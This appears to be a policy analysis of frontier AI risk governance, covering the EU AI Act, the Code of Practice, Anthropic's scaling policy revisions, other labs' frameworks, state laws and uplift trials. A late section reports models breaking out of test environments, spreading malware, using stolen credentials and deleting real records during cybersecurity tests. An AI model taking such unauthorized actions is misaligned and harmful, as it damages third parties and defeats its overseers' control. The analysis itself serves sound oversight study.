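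Article 9 of the Act covers risk management for high-risk systems. The version that the European Commission proposed in 2021 required that a system's residual risk be "judged acceptable" and that companies eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, traced this language to the EU's regulation on medical devices. Under that regulation, "as far as possible" means that a company must reduce risks only to the point where further reductions would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. The Commission left this definition out of the AI proposal, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino found no clear reason why.

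Surgeons use electrosurgical units to cut tissue with an electric current. A manufacturer could make a unit safer by lowering its power until it no longer worked properly, but under this definition device law doesn't require that, because patients would lose more than they gained. The 2021 proposal gave AI companies no such assurance. If a company could make a diagnostic system safer by having it refuse to answer most questions, the words "as far as possible" seemed to require it to do so.

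The Commission had already interpreted "as far as possible" strictly for medical devices. In 2010 it objected to an international standard that treated the phrase much like Britain's "as low as reasonably practicable", which excuses a company from precautions whose cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk. The revised standard excluded economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then complained that nobody knew when to stop reducing risk, and some consultants told their clients to keep the cost-benefit analysis in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino feared that AI companies would also weigh costs in private while claiming not to.

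They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which required companies to weigh precautions against a system's potential benefits and required that the remaining risk be "reasonably" judged acceptable. They pointed out that weighing can also make a rule stricter, since a system may still be too dangerous for the little good it does even after the company has taken every possible precaution. They worried most that the company would do the weighing and settle every doubt in its own favor, so they wanted regulators to issue guidance and the people affected to have a say.

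Legislators took only part of this advice. Under the final Act, adopted in 2024, companies must reduce risks as far as is technically feasible, and they need to deal only with risks they can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users adequate information. But the final text omits "reasonably" from the judgment of acceptability and drops the instruction to weigh precautions against benefits. It requires the remaining risk to be acceptable without defining what that means.

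Suppose a program for ranking emergency calls wrongly gives low priority to 1 in 100 urgent calls, and human dispatchers make the same mistake with 3 in 100. A risk-benefit test would favor the program, because withholding it would triple the number of mistakes. Article 9 neither requires nor forbids that comparison. The company has to decide whether 1 in 100 is acceptable, and in most cases it also certifies its own compliance. Technical standards may eventually help, but Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubted that standards bodies, whose members come largely from the industry, have the legitimacy to decide how much risk to people's rights is acceptable.

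Elsewhere, the Act does account for the harm of keeping a system off the market. For exceptional reasons, such as protecting people's lives, a national authority may allow a high-risk system onto the market for a limited time before its assessment is finished, though the system must still meet the same standard.

Companies will have longer than planned to work out what "acceptable" means. Article 9 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone this to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety laws, such as toys and elevators.

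### The Code of Practice for the most advanced models

Article 9 doesn't apply to a frontier model as such. Under the Act, the companies that make the most advanced models must instead assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that could spread across society. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes one way to do this. Independent experts drafted its Safety and Security chapter, which was published in July 2025 and lists Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) as chairs. The European Commission (2025) says companies can rely on the Code to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

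Commitment 4 of the chapter describes how a company decides whether to go ahead with a model. For each systemic risk, the company defines measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It explains which tiers are acceptable and why, then compares the model with them, leaving a safety margin in case its tests have missed some of the model's abilities or users find ways around the safeguards. The company may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model, and then repeat the assessment.

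For example, a company might accept a model only if it can complete no more than 30% of a set of hacking tasks. If the company's tests might understate the model's abilities by ten percentage points, it should reject any model that scores above 20%. A model that scored 25% would fail, no matter how much time it saved programmers.

The Code does not include benefits among its grounds for accepting a risk. It mentions them in a recital, a statement of principle at the start of the chapter. The recital encourages companies to develop safeguards that remove a danger while preserving useful abilities, such as filters that block help with biological weapons without unduly hampering medical research. If two filters both make the risk acceptable, a company has reason to choose the one that interferes less with medical work. But the recital doesn't permit the company to use that filter if only the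 cruder one makes the risk acceptable.

Another recital endorses the precautionary principle, especially for risks that scientists can't yet fully assess. Under this recital, companies should consider where current research and adoption trends are heading when they identify risks. This is much weaker than the strong form of the principle that Sunstein criticized, because it doesn't require companies to prove a model safe before they continue.

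The Code therefore requires a minimum safety threshold but lets the company propose where to set it. A company can consider a model's benefits when it defines its tiers, much as a British committee considered economic factors before setting limits on hazardous substances. However, the British committee included workers and consulted the public. Under the Code, the main check is the Commission, which receives the company's reasoning and has been able to fine companies since August 2026.

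### Anthropic's move from a limit to weighing

Anthropic wrote the first policy of this kind for itself in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". If the company couldn't implement the required safeguards in time, it would have to pause.

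The promise had an exception that grew over time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival had reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Both exceptions were in footnotes, and many readers thought the promise was unconditional.

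In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the new approach. Every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report, which must include a "risk-benefit determination" explaining whether, and if so why, the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the decision.

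Anthropic's policy adds a safeguard for decisions that rely on marginal risk. Anthropic might conclude that AI companies together impose a high risk on the world, but that its own models add little because rivals' models are just as dangerous. If that argument plays a major role in a decision, the report must be approved by both the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest. Anthropic must also publish how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals', what good it does by continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

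Anthropic still recommends a threshold for the industry as a whole. For example, once a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make chemical or biological weapons, its developer should make a strong argument that users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The model's benefits could not substitute for that argument, however large they were. For models that could dramatically accelerate AI research, Anthropic promises to meet the same kind of standard, and to delay its own work if necessary, if it is clearly ahead of everyone else or if all its rivals with such models have strong safeguards. When it has no clear lead and some of those rivals lack strong safeguards, it weighs risks against benefits instead.

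The company has also revised the thresholds that remain. In February its highest threshold for biological weapons covered damage far beyond that of Covid-19. Since May it has covered damage comparable to Covid-19, but only if a model could replace the rare specialists whose skills such a weapon now requires. In July the company clarified when it would consider AI research to be automated. The threshold would not be met if AI tools made research much faster but other factors slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed constant.

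Each change may be sensible, and the first makes the rule stricter in one respect. But in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expects AI companies to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He thinks they should need much better reasons to do so, especially when a release is near. The FDA could not rewrite the Delaney clause when it concluded that two cosmetic dyes were harmless. This prevented convenient exceptions, but it also kept a mistaken rule in place.

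### How Anthropic's reports weigh benefits

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic judged that the risks from its models were low and that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test". Its evidence of benefits was mostly about what it can do because it is among the leading AI developers. It cited its discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits, its published safety methods that other developers use, and its advice to governments. It also reported that more than 10,000 scientists had used its literature-search tools in the previous 28 days.

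The FDA judges drugs differently. The benefit of arsenic trioxide is that patients live longer, and reviewers give its manufacturer no credit for setting other drug companies a good example. Anthropic took its unusual approach in order to count only benefits that the rest of the industry wouldn't provide anyway. If another company's model is just as good at debugging a payroll program, the public loses little when Claude isn't available. The report assessed the danger of Anthropic's models without a similar discount for the danger from rivals, which made the comparison tougher on the company than it might have been.

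But the report put no number on either the risks or the benefits, so nobody can tell how high the risk would have to be for the company to fail its own test. It might be one chance of catastrophe in a million a year, or one in a hundred. The report also left a potentially large harm out of the comparison. Anthropic's progress may help rivals build dangerous models sooner, because they can train on Claude's outputs, infer how Claude works or attract investment because of its success. Anthropic said it wasn't obvious whether faster AI development does more good than harm.

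METR (2026), an outside research group that evaluates AI models, also questioned Anthropic's assessment of risk. It found that the company's report did not adequately support the conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research.

In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning those that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". It cited uncertainty after incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company also disclosed in the report that its bioweapon filters had been off for contractors for eleven months.

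Anthropic nevertheless reached the same conclusion as in February. A Benzinga article on Webull reports that the company still thought its models passed the cost-benefit test, though it acknowledged that this could change. Mowshowitz writes that the benefits it listed included its cautious handling of Mythos, its refusal to relax its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and its support for state safety laws. Mowshowitz admired the company for disclosing so many of its mistakes, but thought it couldn't be objective about whether it should exist in its present form.

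If the benefits were far larger than the risks in February, a modest increase in risk should not change the verdict, so the unchanged verdict doesn't prove that the test is meaningless. But a company that had decided to continue regardless of the evidence would have reached the same verdict, and readers can't rule that out until Anthropic describes a result that would make it stop. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not.

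### Whether a company should hold back alone

Anthropic dropped the pause because it sees a collective action problem. If it stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models, which might leave the world less safe than if it had continued. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

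This argument can be correct for each company separately and still allow the total risk to rise. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 2% if attackers have no advanced model, and 5% if they have at least one. Two companies have such models, and each expects the other to release. Each can truthfully say that its own release adds nothing to the risk. Both release, and the risk rises by three percentage points. Neither company could have prevented this by holding back alone, but an agreement or law that bound both could have. Anthropic accepts this, and says its recommendations would probably be best implemented by having outside bodies judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers.

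The example assumes that each company's decision has no effect on the other. The February Risk Report gives reasons to doubt that. If releasing Claude helps rivals catch up, then Anthropic is partly responsible for some of the danger from rivals and can't treat all of it as unavoidable. A pause by a leading company might slow the whole field a little, and might set the company back less than companies fear. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI stopped its training runs for two weeks in 2026 after a serious security failure, without losing the race to China. Two weeks is too short to show what a six-month pause would do.

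Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to view it more favorably. They thought dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have drawn far more attention than publishing a worrying report. A real pause might also have persuaded governments to act, but Williams and Freund had never thought one very likely. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards. They concluded that it was better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't keep.

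That is a good argument for replacing a promise that nobody would keep, but not for replacing it with such a weak one. Williams and Freund suggested some easy additions, such as requiring board approval before Anthropic deploys any model above a certain capability level. They also thought that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. They worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise but not the new reports.

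Mowshowitz was less forgiving, saying in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. In November 2026, more than 1,000 people signed a statement organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They objected that Anthropic warns about AI that can improve itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the end of Anthropic's commitment to pause.

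The signers and Anthropic disagree partly about a factual question: whether Anthropic's work speeds up other developers. Its participation may do some good if rivals would build self-improving AI just as soon without it, but may make the problem worse if its success draws in money and speeds up everyone else. The risk-benefit determination should address this question, and in February Anthropic said that it didn't know the answer.

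### Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's. Three of the largest treat benefits and rivals in different ways.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, combined the two tests, as Britain's HSE does. It sorted models by how much they would help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. If a model would uniquely enable such an attack and no safeguard could prevent that, Meta would stop developing it. If a model would significantly help attackers but not be enough on its own for an attack, Meta would not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk to a moderate level. Below those limits, Meta would weigh the remaining risk against the benefits of release.

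The word "uniquely" makes the limit depend on marginal risk. Suppose Meta's model can plan a devastating cyberattack, but a rival's model that is already available can do so equally well. Meta's model does not uniquely enable the attack, so its strictest limit doesn't apply. As rivals release more dangerous models, such a limit permits more danger, even though its wording stays the same. In 2026 Meta updated its policy as the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which also covers the risk that people lose control of a model.

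OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is closer to a pure threshold. The first version, from 2023, allowed OpenAI to deploy a model only if it rated the model's risk after safeguards as medium or lower. The April 2025 version rates capabilities instead. A model with "high" capability in biology, cybersecurity or AI research needs safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it, and a model with "critical" capability also needs them during development. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework has no provision allowing a more useful model to pose more of this risk.

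But OpenAI may require weaker safeguards if a rival releases a model with high or critical capability and inadequate protection. It must first confirm that the rival has done so, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. This last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it does so only if the rival has decent safeguards, since almost any safeguard is more protective than none.

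Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra precautions. When a model reaches one, the company releases it widely only after a senior internal body judges that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The framework presents its measures against model theft as recommendations for the whole industry, because they protect society much less if other companies leave equally powerful models unguarded.

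All four companies therefore let rivals' behavior affect their own standards, but at different stages. Meta considered rivals when measuring a danger, OpenAI may consider them when choosing safeguards, and Anthropic may consider them when deciding whether to proceed. Of the four policies, only Anthropic's requires a published explanation of why the benefits justify the risks. The FDA also compares a new drug with the alternatives, but it demands more of the drug when good treatments exist, whereas under these policies a company can hold a new model to a lower standard when dangerous models already exist.

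The difference makes some sense, because a new drug adds little for patients who already have a good one, and attackers who already have a dangerous model gain little from another. But users who already have a good model also gain little from another, so a company that discounts its model's risks because of rivals' models should discount its benefits too.

### What state laws require

American states have turned company policies of this kind into legal duties, mostly without choosing a test. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. They must publish a framework that explains how they identify catastrophic risks, what safeguards they use and how they review both before deploying a model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure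 more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It sets no threshold for how likely such an incident must be before a company has to hold a model back.

A company could therefore comply with SB 53 by describing either a strict threshold or a loose weighing of risks and benefits. Once it publishes a framework, however, the state can fine it up to $1 million for each violation of its own rules. This gives the law some force, but it also makes precise promises riskier for the company than vague ones. The state could easily show that a company broke a promise never to release a model scoring above 20% on a hacking test, but it could hardly ever show that a company broke a promise to release a model only when the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic keeps its legal compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

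An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

New York's legislature passed a similar rule in June 2025. The original text of its RAISE Act prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended version, which takes effect in January 2027, drops the prohibition and relies on published frameworks and incident reports, much like California's law.

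The word "unreasonable" would probably have let courts consider benefits. Fraser and Bello y Villarino explain that courts in negligence cases compare the likelihood and severity of harm with the cost of precautions and their effect on the activity's usefulness. Suppose a model would save 1,000 lives a year through better medicine and had a 1% yearly chance of enabling an attack that killed 100 people. The expected loss is one life a year, and a court might well call that reasonable. But since 2016 the EPA has had to decide whether a chemical poses an "unreasonable risk" without considering costs. New York's courts would have had to choose between these two readings, and companies would not have known which one applied until somebody sued.

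### A federal ban on superintelligence

Congress has not passed a law that sets a standard for releasing frontier models. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would have required developers of advanced AI to take part in a federal testing program before deployment. The bill did not tell officials what results should lead to a refusal, and it left most of the approval standard to be decided later.

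Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department to oversee the technology. The bill has not become law. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

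The bill resembles the Delaney clause in that it would ban any system with a listed trait, regardless of how small the danger or how great the benefit. But the public lost little when the clause kept a dye out of lipstick, and far more is at stake with superintelligence. If Bostrom is right that it could cure aging, banning it would give up a greater benefit than any product rule in history has. An exception for useful systems, however, would leave people exposed to the danger if superintelligence could kill everyone.

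The bill's effects would also depend heavily on its list of precursor traits. *Reason* magazine objected that the bill would criminalize some of today's AI. Defining a trait too broadly would repeat the mistake Congress made with saccharin, when it treated cancer in rats as conclusive. If a definition were too narrow, a company could build a system that fell just short of it, and falling short would not show how dangerous the system was.

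## Whether a frontier model's risks and benefits can be measured

A company that promises to keep risk below a limit has to measure the risk, and one that weighs risks against benefits has to measure both. Drug regulators get these measurements from trials. Carpenter and Ezell set out the conditions that make this possible and concluded in 2024 that frontier AI might not yet meet them, but that better testing and experience with lighter rules could change that.

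### The conditions behind drug approval

A drug regulator has a definable product to approve. A molecule is the same in every pill, so what doctors learn from one patient helps them treat the next. A model is easier to change, because its developer or a customer can train it further or connect it to software that lets it browse the internet and run programs. There is no clear rule for when a changed model becomes a new one. Safeguards also make the product harder to define. Anthropic releases its models with filters against hacking but runs its hacking tests with the filters off, so the model it tests is arguably a different product from the one it sells.

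Lawmakers have partly avoided the problem by counting the computing power used in training. The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving AI models, would set the threshold at 10²⁶. But computing power is a poor guide to danger, partly because developers keep learning to build more capable models with less of it. On one standard test of knowledge, a model from late 2023 outperformed the best model of 2021, which was 40 times its size.

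A regulator also has to know which firms to watch. This is fairly easy for frontier AI, because few companies can afford to train a leading model and the data centers they need are hard to hide. But a national regulator can't veto models made abroad. In 2026, the American company Reflection judged the added danger of its model Beam by comparing it with Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

The development of a new model is harder to see than the sale of a new drug. A drug company needs doctors to prescribe its product and insurers to pay for it, while an AI company can use a powerful model internally without selling it. Some of Anthropic's models broke into outside computers during tests, and one was an internal research model about as capable as the company's Mythos 5.

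Those incidents also show how hard it can be to observe AI testing, even for the company that runs it. The FDA knows about a new drug's American trials because the company needs permission to start them. Anthropic learned what its models had done by searching about 141,000 test records, and found three break-ins. That search missed some records, and in August 2026 the company found a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. It then searched about 481 million records to check for others. Drug companies don't always do the further studies they promise, but the FDA at least has a list of those studies to check. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

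Frontier AI is furthest from meeting the last condition, that regulators know the hazards and can estimate their probabilities. Many drugs strain the liver, so reviewers know to look for liver damage. They also know how to measure it and how often it leads to a transplant. There are no comparable records for an AI-assisted epidemic because one has never happened. Testers can invent scenarios, but they tend to choose ones they already fear. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

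### Capability tests and uplift trials

The cheapest way to judge a model's danger is a capability test, in which researchers give the model a set of problems and score its answers. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Until around then, companies could cite models' poor scores on such tests as evidence that the models would give a would-be attacker little help. A poor score is still reassuring, but a high one is hard to interpret because someone who wants to misuse a model also has to ask it the right questions, notice its mistakes and do the physical work.

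An uplift trial measures how much the model helps a person do all of that. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, then compare the results, much as a drug trial compares a drug with a placebo. Earlier trials in biology were mostly small. A table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes trials with 8, 10 and 30 participants.

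In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to complete tasks similar to the steps of making a virus. One group could use the internet. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

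The trial had too few successes in either group to show whether the models helped. Its results are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The AI group did get further on average, with more people completing 21 of the 22 tracked steps. To have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6% to 12%, a trial would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as this one had.

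AI seems to help more when the work is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on written questions and programming tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes in a review of both studies. A regulator who saw only the computer study would think the models much more dangerous than a regulator who saw only the laboratory study. The laboratory study is closer to what an attacker would have to do, but Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to find. An attacker might also spend more than the study's eight weeks learning to use the models well, whereas about 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded a picture of their work to ask what had gone wrong.

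Uplift trials are also slow. METR, one of whose researchers worked on the laboratory trial, says the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and that companies released four new frontier models while it was running. A company usually has days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR therefore suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check whether the quicker capability tests are reliable. A company could release a model between trials and tighten its safeguards if the next trial's results were worrying. As METR acknowledges, this works only if the company can still change the model after release and the danger in the meantime is tolerable.

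Reflection chose a faster and weaker method for Beam. In Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a few novices used either Beam or Kimi K3 to write a plan for a dangerous laboratory procedure, without knowing which model they had. Graders checked each plan for 14 things a workable plan should contain. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, and the sample was too small for a statistically significant result. The comparison was meant to measure marginal risk, so even a convincing tie would show only that Beam was no more helpful than Kimi K3, and both might still be much more helpful than the internet.

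### From uplift to expected harm

A regulator can't work out how many deaths a model will cause just from how much it helps a novice. The number also depends on how many people would try to cause an epidemic, what else might stop them, and how well doctors and governments would respond.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the typical forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to succeed, about five times the true figure. The virologists were the least accurate, with a typical forecast of 40%.

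The forecasters also estimated the chance that in 2028 people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%. For an outbreak that killed exactly 100,000 people, that range equals five to 1,000 expected deaths. After learning the trial's results, the forecasters lowered their median to 0.2%. Their estimates also moved closer together, although the virologists' forecasts show that experts can be wrong about this subject.

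The institute then asked what they would think if a later trial found that 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% without it. This fivefold uplift raised their median estimate of the risk only from 0.3% to 0.7%. A rise of less than fivefold makes sense if novices cause only part of the risk. Suppose novices account for 0.1 percentage points of the original 0.3, and laboratory accidents and skilled attackers account for the other 0.2. Multiplying the novices' share by five gives 0.5, for a total of 0.7%. If novices accounted for only a tenth of the original risk, the same uplift would raise the total to just 0.42%. An uplift trial can estimate how much AI increases novices' success rate, but not how much of the original risk comes from novices.

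Even the smaller of these increases would matter. For an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, raising the annual probability by 0.12 percentage points adds 120 expected deaths a year, and a real outbreak could kill far more.

Cyberattacks are common enough to provide better data. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, found that the limits in companies' safety policies often rest on capability tests alone and have little connection to evidence of real attacks. They suggest using a Bayesian network, which breaks a risk into linked steps, gives each step a probability and updates the probabilities as evidence comes in. They apply the idea to phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. If a criminal sends 10,000 messages, spam filters let 5% through and 4% of recipients are fooled, there are 20 victims.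 If AI makes the messages more convincing and doubles the share fooled to 8%, there are 40 victims, but if AI also improves the filters so that only 2.5% get through, there are 20 again. Researchers can observe each of these numbers, which they can't do for attempts to start an epidemic.

### Turning a limit on risk into a limit on capability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes limits on what a model can do, which AI companies mostly use, from limits on the harm it is likely to cause. Aviation uses the second kind. Under American guidance, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight.

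Koessler and colleagues would use a limit on risk to set a limit on capability. A regulator or company first decides how much extra risk is acceptable. It then identifies the ways a model could cause harm and works out how capable the model would have to be to exceed the risk limit. That level of capability becomes the working limit, and a model that reaches it needs stronger safeguards.

For example, suppose that 20 groups a year try to carry out a deadly attack and each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of success, so that the yearly risk is 1 in 5,000. If the regulator will accept an increase of 1 in 5,000, a model may at most double each group's chance of success. Now suppose that 200 groups are trying. The yearly risk is already 1 in 500, and the same allowance permits the model to raise each group's chance by only 10%. The limit on capability therefore depends on how many groups are trying,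 which intelligence agencies may be able to estimate but AI companies can't. A trial the size of the laboratory study could not distinguish a 10% increase from a doubling.

Because such estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues say that limits on risk should inform decisions but not settle them. Crossing a limit might oblige the company to notify its board or run more tests. They still think setting limits is worthwhile, because a company that names a limit in advance will find it harder to decide afterward that whatever risk it found was acceptable. But the limit would also give the company a new reason to underestimate the risk. One remedy is to ask different experts about each step of an attack, so that nobody can easily skew the overall estimate.

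Other industries offer little help in choosing the number. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of rules on accidents that kill 1,000 people, in which the acceptable yearly probability ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Regulators have often copied their limits from each other, and few have worked them out from costs and benefits.

### Harm during testing

An AI test can harm people who don't know about it. A clinical trial can also injure its participants, but they have agreed to the risk, and researchers usually start with a low dose and stop if something goes wrong.

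In September 2026 Anthropic described the four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. Each happened during a test in which the company told the model to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target and said that the model had no internet access. The model did have internet access, because an outside partner had set up the tests incorrectly.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used stolen credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model usually carried on until the evidence was unmistakable. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was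 a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company shared the fictional target's name. It downloaded users' data and deleted records.

These failures were rare. They came from seven runs, while Anthropic's final search covered hundreds of millions of records. The company found no sign that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to hide what they had done. It also believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet.

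Better isolation would help, but it has limits. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Testers also sometimes want a realistic setting. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, during which the model took a series of unauthorized actions.

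A safer test may also reveal less. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so the result may be weak evidence of what they would do on the real internet. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed behavior this serious, because they had never combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the setting was real.

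Approval rules that demand more testing will therefore create some risk of their own. The FDA deals with this by requiring permission before a drug's first human trial as well as before its sale. *Certified Safe* would go further and require permission before a company trains a large model, partly because even an unreleased model can be stolen and is a much more attractive target for thieves than a rejected drug.

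### Benefits that depend on the use

The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, so reviewers know which patients to study and what counts as success, but a frontier model has no stated use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that standard risk management begins by defining what a product is for and how people might misuse it, and that most AI developers don't systematically list the misuses. Listing the good uses would be just as hard.

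Tutoring is only one use of AI, and even there the benefit varies widely. Three randomized trials reported in 2026 reached different results:

| Trial | How students used AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Sierra Leone | Teachers led sessions for eight weeks | Math scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
| Oreopoulos and Low, 18 Tennessee middle schools | Khan Academy included an AI tutor, which students seldom used | Small gains, similar to those without the tutor |
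| Liu and colleagues, 30 instructors at an American university | Some sections of a course had access to a tutor | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

For a student at the 50th percentile, the gain in Sierra Leone would mean rising to about the 60th, and the loss at the American university would mean falling to about the 36th. The trials used different tutors, student ages and measures of success, so they can't show exactly why the results differ. But a regulator couldn't have learned the benefit of AI tutoring from any one trial, and averaging them wouldn't help unless the regulator knew how many students would use AI in each way.

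To find a model's total benefit, a regulator would have to estimate the benefit of each important use, multiply it by the number of people who would use the model that way, and add up the results. As in Anthropic's risk reports, the regulator wouldn't count benefits that people could get from other models.

Revenue is one possible measure of benefit, since people pay for what they find useful. Maritime regulators used airlines' revenues to estimate how much benefit justifies the risk of one death, then applied the ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because a company's revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific discovery that someone makes with its model.

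Drug regulators don't know every use of the drugs they approve either. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one disease, doctors can prescribe it for others. But the agency has good evidence for at least one use, and patients usually need a prescription to get the drug. A general-purpose AI model is released with no approved use, and people can try it on any problem without needing anything like a prescription.

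### Approving applications or models

One solution is to approve specific uses, as the AI Now Institute argues in its report on lessons from the FDA. A regulator could compare radiologists with a program that reads X-rays, or ordinary lessons with an AI tutor, and count both the harm and the benefit. This is how the FDA already reviews many medical devices that contain AI.

But some of the worst risks come from the model itself. A criminal can ask a general chatbot for help with a cyberattack, and a review of applications would not catch this. Anthropic's models broke into other companies, and some of those models did so before anyone had built a product on them. Koessler and colleagues think that limits on developers are most justified when a single event could do enormous harm and there is no downstream company to hold responsible.

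A government could use a risk-benefit test for applications and a minimum safety threshold for models, so that each test applies where the evidence suits it best. But no agency would then weigh a model's overall benefits against its risks. An agency that judged models only by their dangers might block one that thousands of useful applications depend on, and the agencies that had approved those applications would have no say.

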